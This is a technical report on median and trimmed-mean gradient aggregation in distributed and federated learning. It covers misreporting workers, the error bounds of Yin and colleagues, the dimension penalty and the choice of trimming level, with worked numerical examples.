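# Median and trimmed-mean gradient aggregation when participants can misreport

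## Why averaging gradients is unsafe, and who might misreport

Median and trimmed-mean gradient aggregation are two ways to combine the work of many computers that train one machine-learning model together. Training adjusts the model's parameters, a large set of numbers, to lower a loss, which measures how badly the model does on some data. In distributed training, the data are spread across many participants, called workers. Each worker uses its own data to compute a gradient, a list of the rates at which the loss changes with each parameter. Each entry in the list is called a coordinate. A server collects the gradients, combines them into one, and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Most systems average the gradients. When some reports may be unreliable, the server can instead use the median or trimmed mean, which work on each coordinate separately and limit the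 influence of extreme values.

How much to doubt the workers depends on who they are. In a data centre they are one company's own machines, and the worry is broken hardware. In federated learning they are the owners of the data, such as phone users, hospitals and banks, who keep the data at home and send only gradients. More recently, they have also been strangers who contribute computing power to train language models. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025), a paper on paying such contributors, describes a live run of a 1.2-billion-parameter model in which nobody had to register or seek approval. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a 72-billion-parameter model trained over ordinary internet links by paid participants who joined and left as they pleased. *Agora* (2026) describes a 40-day run of an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 330 contributor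 nodes, most of them consumer graphics cards.

### One round of training

Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, set out the standard round. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, add a distinction that matters a good deal here, between the gradient a worker computes and the one it reports. With that distinction a round has four steps:

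1. The server sends the current parameters θ to all n workers.
2. Worker i computes a gradient gᵢ on its own data.
3. Worker i sends a report rᵢ. An honest worker sends rᵢ = gᵢ.
4. The server averages the reports and takes a step: new θ = θ − η · (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n, where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Averaging is a sensible default when workers report their gradients honestly. The average of their gradients is the gradient of their average loss, so a small step against it lowers that loss, which is usually the server's objective, and random errors in the individual gradients partly cancel. But the server receives only the report rᵢ. To check it against the worker's gradient gᵢ, the server would need the worker's data and would have to repeat the computation, which would leave little reason to distribute the work.

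### How one report can fix the average

Suppose that worker n wants the average to equal some vector U. It solves (g₁ + … + gₙ₋₁ + rₙ)/n = U for its own report and gets

rₙ = n·U − (g₁ + … + gₙ₋₁).

If three honest workers report 1, 2 and 3 in some coordinate, a fourth can make the average −10 by sending −46 (own calculation). More generally, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single worker can make any weighted sum of the reports with non-zero weights equal any vector it likes. The server could set the liar's weight to zero, but only if it knew who the liar was. Chen and colleagues point out that averaging a random subset does not help either if the attacker can foresee the random draw.

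To use the formula, the attacker needs only the sum of the others' reports, which an ordinary participant can estimate if it knows η and n. Each round it receives the new parameters, so it can calculate the last average from the change in θ, multiply by n and subtract its own report. This gives the sum of the others' reports from the previous round, which is a reasonable estimate of the current sum if the model has moved only a little. An attacker who only wants to sabotage training doesn't need the sum, since replacing gₙ by rₙ shifts the average by (rₙ − gₙ)/n whatever the others send.

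A report of −46 among 1, 2 and 3 is easy to spot, and a server can limit the length of reports before it averages them. Lidin and colleagues similarly scale each update relative to the median length before averaging, so that no participant dominates through size alone, and a validator scores contributions and selects which to include. With a limit on length, a liar can no longer set the average to any value they choose. If no report may be longer than C, replacing one honest report with a false one can shift the average by at most 2C/n (own calculation). But the liar still chooses the direction, and can choose the same one every round.

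### Faulty, malicious and self-interested workers

Researchers in distributed computing call a participant Byzantine if it may do anything, whether through a fault or through malice. Faults and malice should be considered separately because a faulty participant does not plan what it reports.

Hardware faults are common enough to matter at scale. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result without signaling an error. The wrong value can pass through the gradients into the parameters while the loss shows no obvious anomaly, as *TrainSDC* (2026) notes. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) cite Meta's count of six job interruptions from this cause in 54 days of training, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while it trained Gemini. They also obtained fifteen machines that had failed a cloud provider's checks and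 ran each beside a healthy one. On twelve of the fifteen, the gradient differed from the correct one by less than 2 percent of its length at every step, and the largest difference on any machine was about 5 percent. The typical error is therefore far smaller than the −46 above. Even so, the loss spiked on some of the machines during fine-tuning, and in some cases the spikes ruined the model's parameters.

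The literature assumes the worst about malicious workers. In Chen and colleagues' model, they know all the data on every machine, the server's program and even its random numbers. They can collude, and the attacker can take over different machines in different rounds. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) still assumes that attackers have full knowledge and collaborate. Few real attackers know that much, but the assumption is useful because a guarantee that holds against such an opponent also holds against weaker ones. Attackers can also do joint damage without communicating. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tests a case in which two of four clients each multiply their honest update by −10. The rationale is that two competing suppliers might each want to sabotage a shared model independently.

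A self-interested, or strategic, worker misreports when doing so benefits it. Chen and Wang (2026) describe two such motives in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*. A worker may inflate its gradient to pull the model towards its own data, or it may add noise so that its competitors end up with a worse model. When choosing an aggregation rule, we can treat the second motive as malice, since that worker gains from the damage itself. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) make a similar distinction in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*. They divide participants in shared computer services into Byzantine, altruistic and rational, and they class as Byzantine anyone who values harm to the system or its users.

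| Worker | What it wants | What it knows | Whether it coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Nothing; the error is an accident | Nothing it can use | Not on purpose, though one software bug can hit many workers alike |
| Malicious | To damage the model or steer it to a chosen target | In the standard worst case, everything, including the honest reports | Assume that it does |
| Self-interested | A model that does well on its own data | Its own data, each round's model and usually the rule; the others' reports only by inference | Usually assumed not to; coalitions need a separate check |

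The last cell is a convenient convention. Aiyer and colleagues assume that rational participants do not collude, and they reclassify any who do as Byzantine.

### A worker that only wants a good model

It is tempting to think that a worker with no competitor to hurt and no secret to hide has no reason to lie. Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, show with a small example that it may. Four clients (their word for workers) train a model with a single parameter x, and their losses are

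- client 1: x²
- client 2: (x − 1)² + 1
- client 3: 3(x − 2)² + 2
- client 4: (x − 0.5)² + 3

Training alone, the clients would pick x = 0, 1, 2 and 0.5. Honest training together minimises their average loss, 1.5x² − 3.75x + 4.8125, and settles at x = 1.25. If client 1 instead triples its gradient in every round, sending 6x rather than 2x, the server in effect minimises 2x² − 3.75x + 4.8125. Training then settles at x = 0.9375, closer to client 1's preferred value of 0.

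| | Loss at x = 1.25 | Loss at x = 0.9375 |
|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 1.56 | 0.88 |
| Client 2 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Client 3 | 3.69 | 5.39 |
| Client 4 | 3.56 | 3.19 |
| Average | 2.47 | 2.62 |

These results are this report's own calculation from the four formulas. Client 1 gains, client 3 loses heavily and the average gets worse. Clients 2 and 4 also happen to gain, so only client 3 would have reason to complain. Client 1 has no natural point at which to stop raising its factor. With a factor of 10 the model would settle at 0.5, and larger factors would bring it as close to 0 as client 1 likes, provided the learning rate is small enough for training to settle.

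The lie is also hard to recognise. A client whose loss really was 3x² would send the same reports, and client 3, which is honest, has a factor of 3 in its loss.

The incentive to misreport in this example comes from heterogeneity, the differences between honest workers' gradients caused by differences in their data. If all four clients had the same loss, they would all want the same x, and none could gain by pulling the model elsewhere. The example proves that the incentive can exist, but it doesn't show how strong it is in practice, because it has one parameter, no noise and three clients who never respond.

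Chen and Wang quantify the effect of misreporting for a simple task in which N agents estimate the average of their means. (Their agents exchange parameters with neighbours and have no server, but the agents' influences still average out.) An agent that multiplies its gradients by a factor a > 1 throughout cuts its own squared error, in the long run, to (N/(a + N − 1))² times its value under honest reporting. The average squared error over all agents rises by ((a − 1)/(a + N − 1))² times the squared distance between the agent's mean and the overall mean. With ten agents and a = 3, the misreporting agent's error falls by about 31 percent, and the average error rises by just under 3 percent of that squared distance (own calculation). Adding more agents does not by itself prevent this, because the agent can choose a larger factor. Among a hundred agents, a = 3 reduces its error by only about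 4 percent, but a = 101 reduces it to a quarter of the honest value.

Other agents can do the same. Chakarov and colleagues studied one-round mean estimation in which every client may scale its report. They found that when there are many clients, they exaggerate on average at equilibrium, and all of them end up with higher error than under honest reporting.

### Two traditions

Two bodies of work address these problems. In Byzantine learning, researchers assume that enough workers are honest, usually a majority, and prove a limit on the damage that the rest can do. They also need a figure for how many workers are not honest, and Chen and colleagues assume that the server knows an upper bound, perhaps from past failure statistics. In mechanism design, a branch of economics, researchers assume that every participant has a goal and study whether telling the truth serves it best. A rule is strategyproof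 if no single worker can do better than report truthfully, whatever the others report.

The four clients show why the first approach may not be enough. Each would prefer a value other than 1.25 and so has a reason to exaggerate, which means the server can't assume that three of the four are honest. Aiyer and colleagues made this objection about shared services in general in 2005, arguing that a limit on the number of faults can't be assumed when everyone may gain by deviating. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) apply it to machine learning in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, where they consider it more realistic that every user tries to move the result towards its own target. That seems right for hospitals or firms with different data, but not for a company's own accelerators, because a faulty chip has no target and incentives can't fix it.

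The traditions also disagree about whether a worker with unusual data is a problem. The conference version of *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lists biases in local datasets among the causes of failure, alongside software bugs and attackers. A mechanism designer sees such a worker as a participant with an unusual but legitimate interest, and the rule is supposed to elicit its true gradient.

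A rule can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a rule picks the smallest of several reported numbers, and each worker wants the result as close as possible to its own true number. The worker with the smallest number already gets what it wants. Any other worker can change the result only by reporting a number lower still, which moves the result further from its own true number. The rule is therefore strategyproof, but as Jia (2026) points out in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, one faulty or malicious worker can lower the result without limit. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the reported vectors, prevents a colluding minority from moving it wherever they like, but it isn't strategyproof. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that a single worker can sometimes bring it closer to its own target by lying. The average fails both tests, since a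 worker that sets U to its own gradient in the formula above gets exactly the update it wants.

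## Computing the median and the trimmed mean, and the error they guarantee

The median and the trimmed mean rank the reports before combining them, so making an already extreme report more extreme does not change the result. Below, m is the number of workers and n is the number of data points each worker holds.

### The two rules

Both rules treat each coordinate separately. In a given coordinate, the m reported values in increasing order are x(1) ≤ x(2) ≤ … ≤ x(m).

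- The median is the middle value. For odd m this is x((m + 1)/2).
- The trimmed mean drops the b smallest and the b largest values and averages the rest: (x(b + 1) + … + x(m − b)) / (m − 2b), where b is less than m/2.

With an even number of workers, there are two middle values. Many definitions of the median average them, while Wang, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited*, take the lower one. The difference can matter when there are few workers. For the reports −46, 1, 2 and 3 from the earlier example, averaging gives 1.5 and taking the lower value gives 1. Papers often state the trimming level as a fraction β of the workers, so that b is βm rounded down. The trimmed mean is the ordinary mean when b = 0 and the median when b is as large as possible.

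In each round the server does the following:

1. It collects m reports, each a list of d numbers, where d is the number of parameters.
2. For each coordinate it lines up the m reported values and finds the middle one, or the b smallest and b largest.
3. It puts the d results together into one vector and uses this in place of the average gradient.

Sorting takes roughly m log m comparisons per coordinate. A selection algorithm, which finds the value of a given rank without a full sort, needs time proportional to m. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, put the server's work at about m·d operations per round, up to logarithmic factors, which is the same order as averaging. The main practical difference from averaging is memory. A server that averages can keep a running total and discard each report as it arrives, but a server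 that ranks the values in a coordinate needs all m of them at once. It can still process the coordinates in blocks, since no coordinate affects another.

The server processes each coordinate separately, so it may trim a worker's value in one coordinate and keep the same worker's value in another, and the resulting vector may not match any worker's report. The result also depends on the choice of axes. If three workers report (0, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 3), the coordinate-wise median is (1, 1). If the server rotates the axes by 45 degrees, takes the median there and rotates the result back, it gets (1.5, 1.5) (own calculation).

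### Five reports

Suppose five workers report 0, 2, 3, 4 and 10 for one coordinate. The table shows what each rule returns for these reports and for several corrupted versions of them (own calculation).

| Reports | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 3.8 | 3 | 3 |
| 0, 2, 3, 4, 1000 | 201.8 | 3 | 3 |
| 0, 2, 3, 4, −1000 | −198.2 | 2 | 1.67 |
| 0, 2, 3, 1000, 1000 | 401 | 3 | 335 |
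| 0, 2, 1000, 1000, 1000 | 600.4 | 1000 | 667.3 |

When the fifth worker changes its report from 10 to 1000, the mean rises to 201.8, but the median and trimmed mean are still 3. If it reports −1000 instead, both shift slightly, because the false value is now below the honest values instead of above them, and different honest values are in the middle. No report below zero could make the shift larger. This example doesn't address whether a worker with its own goal could benefit from such a shift. The last two rows show that the trimmed mean with b = 1 breaks down with two false reports, while the median holds until false reports are a majority.

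### What trimming guarantees

Without any statistical assumptions, trimming guarantees that every surviving value lies within the range of the honest values, provided at most b workers are Byzantine. Suppose one of them reports a value above every honest value. Only other Byzantine values can rank higher, so this value is among the b largest and the server deletes it. The same argument works at the lower end. For odd m, the median is the trimmed mean with b = (m − 1)/2, so it lies within the honest range whenever the Byzantine workers are a minority.

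A surviving false value can still do harm. If two honest workers report 0 and 10 and a third reports 9, trimming one value from each end removes both honest reports and leaves 9, although the honest average is 5. How much damage the liar can do depends on how far apart the honest reports are. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression*, turn this into an exact inequality, their contaminated-trimmed-mean lemma. They write the value reported by honest worker k as

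x_k = θ + d_k + ξ_k.

Here θ is the number the server wants to estimate, d_k is a systematic offset (because this worker's data differ from the others', for instance) and ξ_k is random error. The bound uses six quantities:

- D, the largest offset of any honest worker;
- V, the size of the honest workers' average random error;
- U, the largest random error of any single honest worker;
- m_H, the number of honest workers;
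- b, the number of values trimmed from each end, which must be at least the number of Byzantine workers;
- q = m − 2b, the number of values that survive.

The trimmed mean then differs from θ by at most

(m_H/q)·(D + V) + (3b/q)·(D + U).

The proof uses the fact that the sum of the surviving values equals the sum of all the honest values, minus the honest ones the server deleted, plus the Byzantine ones that survived. The total deviation of the honest values from θ is at most m_H·(D + V). The server deleted at most 2b honest values and kept at most b Byzantine ones. Each of these values, at most 3b in total, is within D + U of θ, the Byzantine ones because they lie between honest values. Dividing by q gives the bound, which does not depend on how large the false reports were.

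V is usually much smaller than U, because random errors partly cancel in an average but not in the worst single report. With 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, b = 10 and no offsets, V would be about 0.1 and U about 3, in units of one worker's typical error. The bound is then 1.125 × 0.1 + 0.375 × 3, or about 1.24 (own calculation). Nine-tenths of it comes from the second term, which is the error added by protecting against Byzantine workers and grows with b.

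Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) had already proved almost the same inequality in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, for honest workers whose data come from one distribution. The 2026 version adds the offset D. More data per worker shrinks V and U but not D, and a better aggregation rule cannot always remove D. Wu and Shi give an example in which three workers report −a, 0 and a, and one of them is lying. The honest average is −a/2 if the third worker is lying and a/2 if the first is. The server receives the same three reports either way, so any number it computes from them is off by at least a/2 in one of these cases. Differences between honest workers also complicate the choice of b.

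### The rates of Yin and colleagues

Yin and colleagues worked out how large V and U are in training for the case without offsets, and their result is still the standard reference for both rules. They assume that all nm data points are independent draws from the same distribution. Each worker keeps the same n points throughout and computes its gradient on all of them. A fraction α of the workers is Byzantine, with the usual worst-case knowledge and freedom to collude.

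The main theorems concern strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at no less than some fixed rate λ in every direction and so have a single minimum. The error is the distance between the trained parameters and the parameters that minimise the expected loss over the whole distribution, not just over the sample. If L is the largest curvature, then after T rounds this distance is at most

(1 − λ/(L + λ))^T × (starting distance) + (2/λ)·Δ,

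where Δ limits how far the combined gradient can be from the true one. The first part fades as training goes on. With L = 10λ, for example, it shrinks by about 9 percent a round. The second part stays however long training lasts, and it depends on the rule.

| | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| Δ, up to logarithmic factors | α/√n + 1/√(nm) + 1/n | α/√n + 1/√(nm) |
| Assumption on the gradients | Bounded variance and skewness | Sub-exponential tails |
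| What the server must know | Nothing about α | An upper bound β on α |

The first term, α/√n, is the error that the Byzantine workers can add. An honest worker's gradient has a random error of order 1/√n, so a false report can be off by about that much without standing out, and a share α of the reports are false. The second term, 1/√(nm), is the ordinary sampling error of all nm data points together. For the trimmed mean, the first term is β/√n, which is of order α/√n only if the server sets β to a fixed multiple of the true α. A server that trims far more than it needs to therefore gets a worse guarantee.

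The assumptions limit how often very large gradients occur. For the median, Yin and colleagues require the gradient to have bounded variance and each coordinate to have absolute skewness at most S. The absolute skewness of a coordinate X is the average of |X − μ|³ divided by σ³, where μ is the mean of X and σ its standard deviation. For the trimmed mean, they make the stronger assumption that each coordinate is sub-exponential, which means that the probability of a large deviation falls at least exponentially with its size, so all moments are finite. Trimming removes extreme values, but the honest values just inside the cut still enter the trimmed mean in full, so the proof has to control the largest of them.

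For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, the same rates apply to the excess loss. For non-convex losses, including those of neural networks, the theorems guarantee only that the norm of the true gradient is at most √2·Δ in at least one round. This guarantee is much weaker, because a point with a small gradient can still be a bad model.

Yin and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error of any algorithm. When the task is to estimate the mean of a normal distribution and each worker is Byzantine with probability α, any algorithm has a constant probability of an error of order at least α/√n + √(d/(nm)). This is because two normal distributions whose means differ by about α/√n are so similar that the Byzantine workers can make the reports look the same in both cases. The trimmed mean therefore has the best possible dependence on α, n and m, and so does the median as long as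 n is at least about as large as m. With n fixed, adding workers does not reduce the α/√n term.

### Numbers for one case

If 10 of 100 workers are Byzantine and each worker has 1,000 data points, α/√n and 1/√(nm) are both 0.0032, and 1/n is 0.001. In units of σ, the standard deviation of one data point's gradient in one coordinate, the rates add up to 0.0063 for the trimmed mean and 0.0073 for the median, while a single honest worker's typical error is 0.032 (own calculation). With 10,000 workers and the same α, the trimmed mean's figure would fall only to 0.0035.

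These sums leave out large constants. Yin and colleagues state the median's full bound for a single coordinate at a fixed parameter setting. With the same m, n and α, and the skewness of a normal distribution, the bound guarantees an error of at most 0.030 with 95 percent confidence (own calculation). At the same confidence, that is about half the error of one honest worker alone (0.062), but nearly five times that of an average of 100 honest workers (0.0062).

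The bound is conservative, however. If the honest reports are normally distributed, we can calculate directly how far ten colluding workers can shift the result in one coordinate. Raising a report never lowers the median or the trimmed mean, so the workers push the result up most by all reporting enormous values. The table gives the results in units of σ (own calculation).

| Rule | Typical random error, all workers honest | Average shift that ten colluders can cause |
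|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0032 | Unlimited |
| Trimmed mean, b = 10 | 0.0033 | 0.0067 |
| Median | 0.0040 | 0.0044 |

Here the median resists the attack better than the trimmed mean, even though its theoretical rate is worse. When everyone is honest, the trimmed mean is nearly as precise as the average, while the median is about a quarter less precise. The rates alone don't show these differences, because the extra 1/n term in the median's rate matters only when m is large relative to n.

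In Yin and colleagues' own experiments, now mainly of historical interest, neither the median nor the trimmed mean was consistently more accurate either. They split MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, at random among the workers, and the Byzantine workers trained on false labels, with each digit y replaced by 9 − y. In a logistic regression with 40 workers, two of them Byzantine, the attack reduced accuracy under averaging from 88.0 to 76.8 percent, while the median reached 87.2 percent and the trimmed mean 86.9. In a small neural network with ten workers, one of them Byzantine, the attack reduced accuracy under averaging from 94.3 to 77.3 percent, while the median reached 87.4 percent and the trimmed mean 90.7.

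### Where the median's extra 1/n comes from

The median of the reports estimates the median of the distribution of a typical worker's report, but the server needs that distribution's mean. The two are equal if the distribution is symmetric but differ if it is skewed, and adding workers reduces the estimate's variance without removing this difference.

A worker's report is an average over n data points, so its distribution becomes more symmetric as n grows. Yin and colleagues quantify this with the Berry–Esseen theorem, under which the cumulative probabilities of an average and a normal distribution differ by at most 0.4748·S/√n at every point. Near the centre, a difference of that size in probability corresponds to a shift of order S/√n standard deviations of the report. That standard deviation is σ/√n, so the shift is of order Sσ/n.

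As an example (own calculation), suppose each worker averages n data points drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The median of such an average is about 1 − 1/(3n), so with n = 1,000 the bias is about 0.0003, which is negligible. The bias exceeds the median's random error only when there are more than about 14n workers. That is 14,000 workers when n = 1,000, but only about 140 when n = 10, which is plausible for phones with little data. Many workers also compute each gradient on a small batch of their data, in which case the batch size replaces n in the bias of a single round.

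In the extreme case n = 1, the median settles at 0.69 instead of 1. The trimmed mean also has this bias and settles at 0.83 with 10 percent trimmed from each end. Its rate has no separate 1/n term because the β/√n term already covers the bias.

### The objection about dimension

So far the numbers have concerned a single coordinate. Yin and colleagues' theorems do cover whole vectors, but the dimension d enters them in an awkward way. Their theorem for the median requires that

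α + √(d·log(1 + nmL̂R)/(m(1 − α))) + 0.4748·S/√n

stay below one half, where L̂ measures how fast the gradients can change and R is the diameter of the set of allowed parameters. The second term alone then forces m to exceed 4d times the logarithm. Their logistic regression has about 7,850 parameters and 40 workers, so the theorem does not cover their own experiment, let alone a large neural network. The skewness term can be demanding too. For one type of linear regression they prove that S is at most 480, and with that value the condition would need over 200,000 data points per worker (own calculation). The theorem for the trimmed mean has no such condition on m, but its error bound grows in proportion to d.

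Zhu and colleagues argue that the fault lies with the rules themselves and not only with the proofs. They assume just that the gradient has bounded covariance, meaning that its variance is at most σ² in every direction. Yin and colleagues instead bound the total variance over all coordinates by V². If the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance σ², then V = σ√d, so a rate stated in terms of V contains a hidden factor of √d. Under the bounded-covariance assumption alone, Zhu and colleagues show that training with the coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean can leave an error of order at least

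σ·√(αd/n),

whereas the lower bound for every possible method is of order

σ·√(α/n + d/(nm)).

If only the first term under the second root mattered, the coordinate-wise rules would be worse by a factor of √d. The intuition is simple. The Byzantine workers can push each coordinate a little, and d small pushes add up to a vector √d times as long as one of them. A rule that looks at whole vectors can notice that the suspicious reports all lean in the same direction, which a coordinate-by-coordinate rule cannot. The geometric median does not escape the problem, and Zhu and colleagues give the same lower bound for it. (The terms contain √α where Yin and colleagues have α because the assumption is weaker. If honest gradients may have heavy tails, the server has more trouble telling a false report from a rare honest one.)

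How much worse the coordinate-wise rules are in practice depends on the second term, d/(nm), which no method can avoid. I calculated the factors below by dividing one rate by the other, leaving out constants. With 10,000 workers, 1,000 data points each, α = 0.1 and only 100 parameters, the coordinate-wise rules are worse by a factor of 9.5, close to √d = 10. With 100 workers and a million parameters instead, the factor is about 3, far below √d = 1,000, because sampling error then dominates even the best method's error. Once d is much larger than the number of Byzantine workers, the factor levels off at roughly the square root of that number. So the full √d penalty applies to small models trained by very many workers, while the theory suggests a much smaller penalty for large models with a few hundred workers.

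The better estimators also require much more computation in their basic form. Filtering repeatedly looks for a direction in which the reports vary more than honest ones should, and removes or down-weights the reports that stand out along it. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this takes about αm²d³ operations. A related method called no-regret takes about (m + d³)·d. With 100 workers and 10,000 parameters, these come to about 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ operations a round, compared with 10⁶ for the median (own calculation). Zhu and colleagues remark that more advanced algorithms could reduce both to about md without hurting the rate, though this figure omits logarithmic factors and is a poor guide to actual running times. The median, the trimmed mean and basic filtering withstand any share of Byzantine workers below one half, but the basic no-regret method withstands only a share below one third. For the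 variants with the best rates, the limit was still unknown.

### Sparse and quantile regression in 2026

More recent theory avoids the dimension problem by assuming more about the model. Wang and colleagues study sparse linear regression, in which only s of the d true parameters differ from zero. One machine acts as the server. It combines the workers' gradients by the median or trimmed mean, uses the result to correct a regression on its own data, and adds a penalty that pushes small parameters to zero. After enough rounds the errors are of order

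- √(s·log d/(nm)) + β·√(s·log d/n) for the trimmed mean, and
- √(s·log d/(nm)) + α·√(s/n) + √s/n for the median.

These rates match the 2018 rates, including the median's extra term, except that the dimension d appears only in a logarithm. If 20 of 10,000 parameters matter (s = 20, d = 10,000), s·log d is about 184.

The result requires training to start from an estimate that is already sparse and fairly accurate. The features must have light tails, though the noise may have heavier ones. The server must be honest, because it relies on its own data. For the trimmed mean, the starting error is guaranteed to fade only if s·log d is smaller than √n. In the example, this would require about 34,000 data points per worker, compared with about 184 under the corresponding condition for the median (own calculation, leaving out constants).

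Wu and Shi take up the case that Yin and colleagues left out, where honest workers have different data. Their method, composite quantile regression, fits several quantiles of the outcome at once, so it can cope with very large errors in the data. The honest workers may differ in their features, noise and baseline levels, but they must share the same slope parameters. With p parameters, the largest error in any one of them is of order

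h² + √(log(2p)/(m_H·n)) + α·√(log(2pm)/n),

where h is a smoothing width that the user chooses. The last two terms again match the 2018 rates up to logarithms. Wu and Shi point out that the contamination term does not vanish as workers join, and they do not claim that the rate is the best possible. It also depends on a set of conditions holding for all honest workers at once, which they verify only in a simple one-parameter model.

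In Wu and Shi's method, each worker rescales its gradient by its own curvature and sends a proposed new parameter vector, which keeps honest reports close together. Near the solution, a gradient is roughly the remaining error times the local curvature, so two honest workers with different curvature would send different raw gradients for the same error, leaving a gap for a false report. In simulations with 20 workers, a fifth of them Byzantine and sending reversed and enlarged reports, the full method had an error of 0.191 when the honest workers differed most, against 0.689 for a trimmed mean of raw gradients. However, the two methods also differed in their starting points and tuning. When Wu and Shi kept everything else equal in that setting, multiplying every gradient by 4 did slightly better than the rescaling, with an error of 0.176 against 0.183, so much of the full method's advantage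 seems to come from the rest of the procedure.

Both methods still require some information about α before training starts. In Wu and Shi's method, the designer supplies an upper bound on α, and the server does not estimate it from the reports. In their simulations, they trimmed 5 percentage points more than the true share from each end, up to a maximum of 40 percent. Wang and colleagues' median needs no trimming level, but the recommended size of its penalty depends on α, which they acknowledge is usually unknown in practice.

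## Setting the trimming level when honest workers disagree or drop out

The server must set the trimming level b before it aggregates, and it cannot determine the right value from the reports. Below, m is the number of workers that take part in a given round, and f is the number of those workers that are Byzantine.

### The permitted range

As the previous section explained, the server needs b ≥ f to keep out false values beyond the honest range, and 2b < m to have anything left to average. Together these conditions require f < m/2. Within these limits, a larger b protects against more false reports but leaves fewer values to average. With 100 workers, the server averages 80 values if b = 10 but only 20 if b = 40.

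Both conditions apply to the workers who report, so a fixed b can fail when some drop out. If b is 10 and only 20 workers report, trimming removes every value. A fixed percentage can also fail, because of rounding. A server that trims 10 percent from each end and rounds down trims nothing when fewer than ten workers report.

The median spares the server this choice, which makes it attractive when nobody knows f, but it can be costly when honest workers disagree.

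### Five honest workers who disagree

Suppose five honest workers report 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10 in one coordinate, with the last two differing because they hold a kind of data that the others lack. The mean is 4. The trimmed mean with b = 1 drops one 0 and one 10 and gives 3.33. The median is 0 and would still be 0 if the last two workers reported 10,000, so the size of two of the five honest reports has no effect on it.

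Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) showed the same effect in training in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. They trained a digit classifier with 20 workers and no attackers, on data in which each digit was rarer than the one before. When the workers held different data, averaging reached 98.8 percent accuracy and the median reached 80.4 percent. When the data were spread evenly, the median reached 97.7 percent. They note that an accuracy below 90 percent in this experiment corresponds to learning only the two or three most common digits. Larger batches did not help, because they reduce random noise in the gradients and the differences were in the data.

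A smaller b would have avoided this loss, but only because everyone was honest. If some of the five reports may be false, several honest averages are possible (own calculation):

| Byzantine workers | Possible honest averages | Largest error of the median | Largest error of the trimmed mean, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2.5 or 5 | 5 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0, 3.33 or 6.67 | 6.67 | 3.33 |

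The trimmed mean looks better in every row, but its result in the last row is misleadingly good, because two liars could have sent 1,000 instead of 10, and b = 1 would not have protected the server.

### Why no rule can tell an unusual worker from a malicious one

An odd report may come from an attacker, and then the server should ignore it, but it may also come from a worker with rare data, which makes it especially valuable. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that the server receives the same numbers either way. A malicious worker can even copy an honest worker's report exactly, so the server can't detect the attacker from that report.

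Wu and Shi prove a general version of their three-worker example. One worker reports −a, another reports a, and the rest report 0. Either of the first two may be lying, so the honest average is a/(m − f) or −a/(m − f), and any estimate is off by at least a/(m − f) in one of the two cases. Since a can be arbitrarily large, no rule can guarantee a limit on its error unless the differences between honest workers are also limited.

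Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, therefore measure a rule's error relative to those differences. A rule has robustness coefficient κ if, for any reports,

(distance from the honest average)² ≤ κ × (average squared distance of honest reports from their own average).

The five reports show why κ can't be as small as we like. Suppose a rule must withstand two liars. If the three workers who reported 0 are the honest ones, the right-hand side is zero because they agree, so the rule must return exactly 0. But the liars may instead be two of those three. The honest reports are then 0, 10 and 10, with an average of 6.67 and an average squared distance of 22.2. Returning 0 gives a squared error of 44.4, so κ is at least 2 (own calculation). The same argument for general m and f gives the lower bound in *Fixing by Mixing*, κ ≥ f/(m − 2f). Any rule with a finite κ against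 two liars in five must therefore ignore two workers in this example, as the median does.

The rules differ when there are fewer liars. With r = f/(m − 2f), Allouah and colleagues find that κ is of order r(1 + r) for the trimmed mean with b = f, and (1 + r)² for the median. For 100 workers this gives, leaving out constant factors (own calculation):

| Byzantine workers | Lower bound for any rule | Trimmed mean, b = f | Median |
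|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.14 | 1.27 |
| 40 | 2 | 6 | 9 |

The median's coefficient never falls below 1, because the median discards the same number of honest reports however many workers lie. The trimmed mean is close to the best possible when the trimming level b equals the number of Byzantine workers f. If the server sets b to 10 and only one worker is Byzantine, it gets the guarantee for ten Byzantine workers, which is about 14 times weaker than the guarantee for one. These coefficients contain no factor for the number of parameters, because the right-hand side already sums the honest differences over all coordinates.

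More training doesn't remove the resulting error. If the average squared distance of honest gradients from their mean is at most G², gradient descent with such a rule is guaranteed only to reduce the squared length of the true gradient to 4κG² plus a term that shrinks with the number of rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee less than order G² times the Byzantine share, however long it runs.

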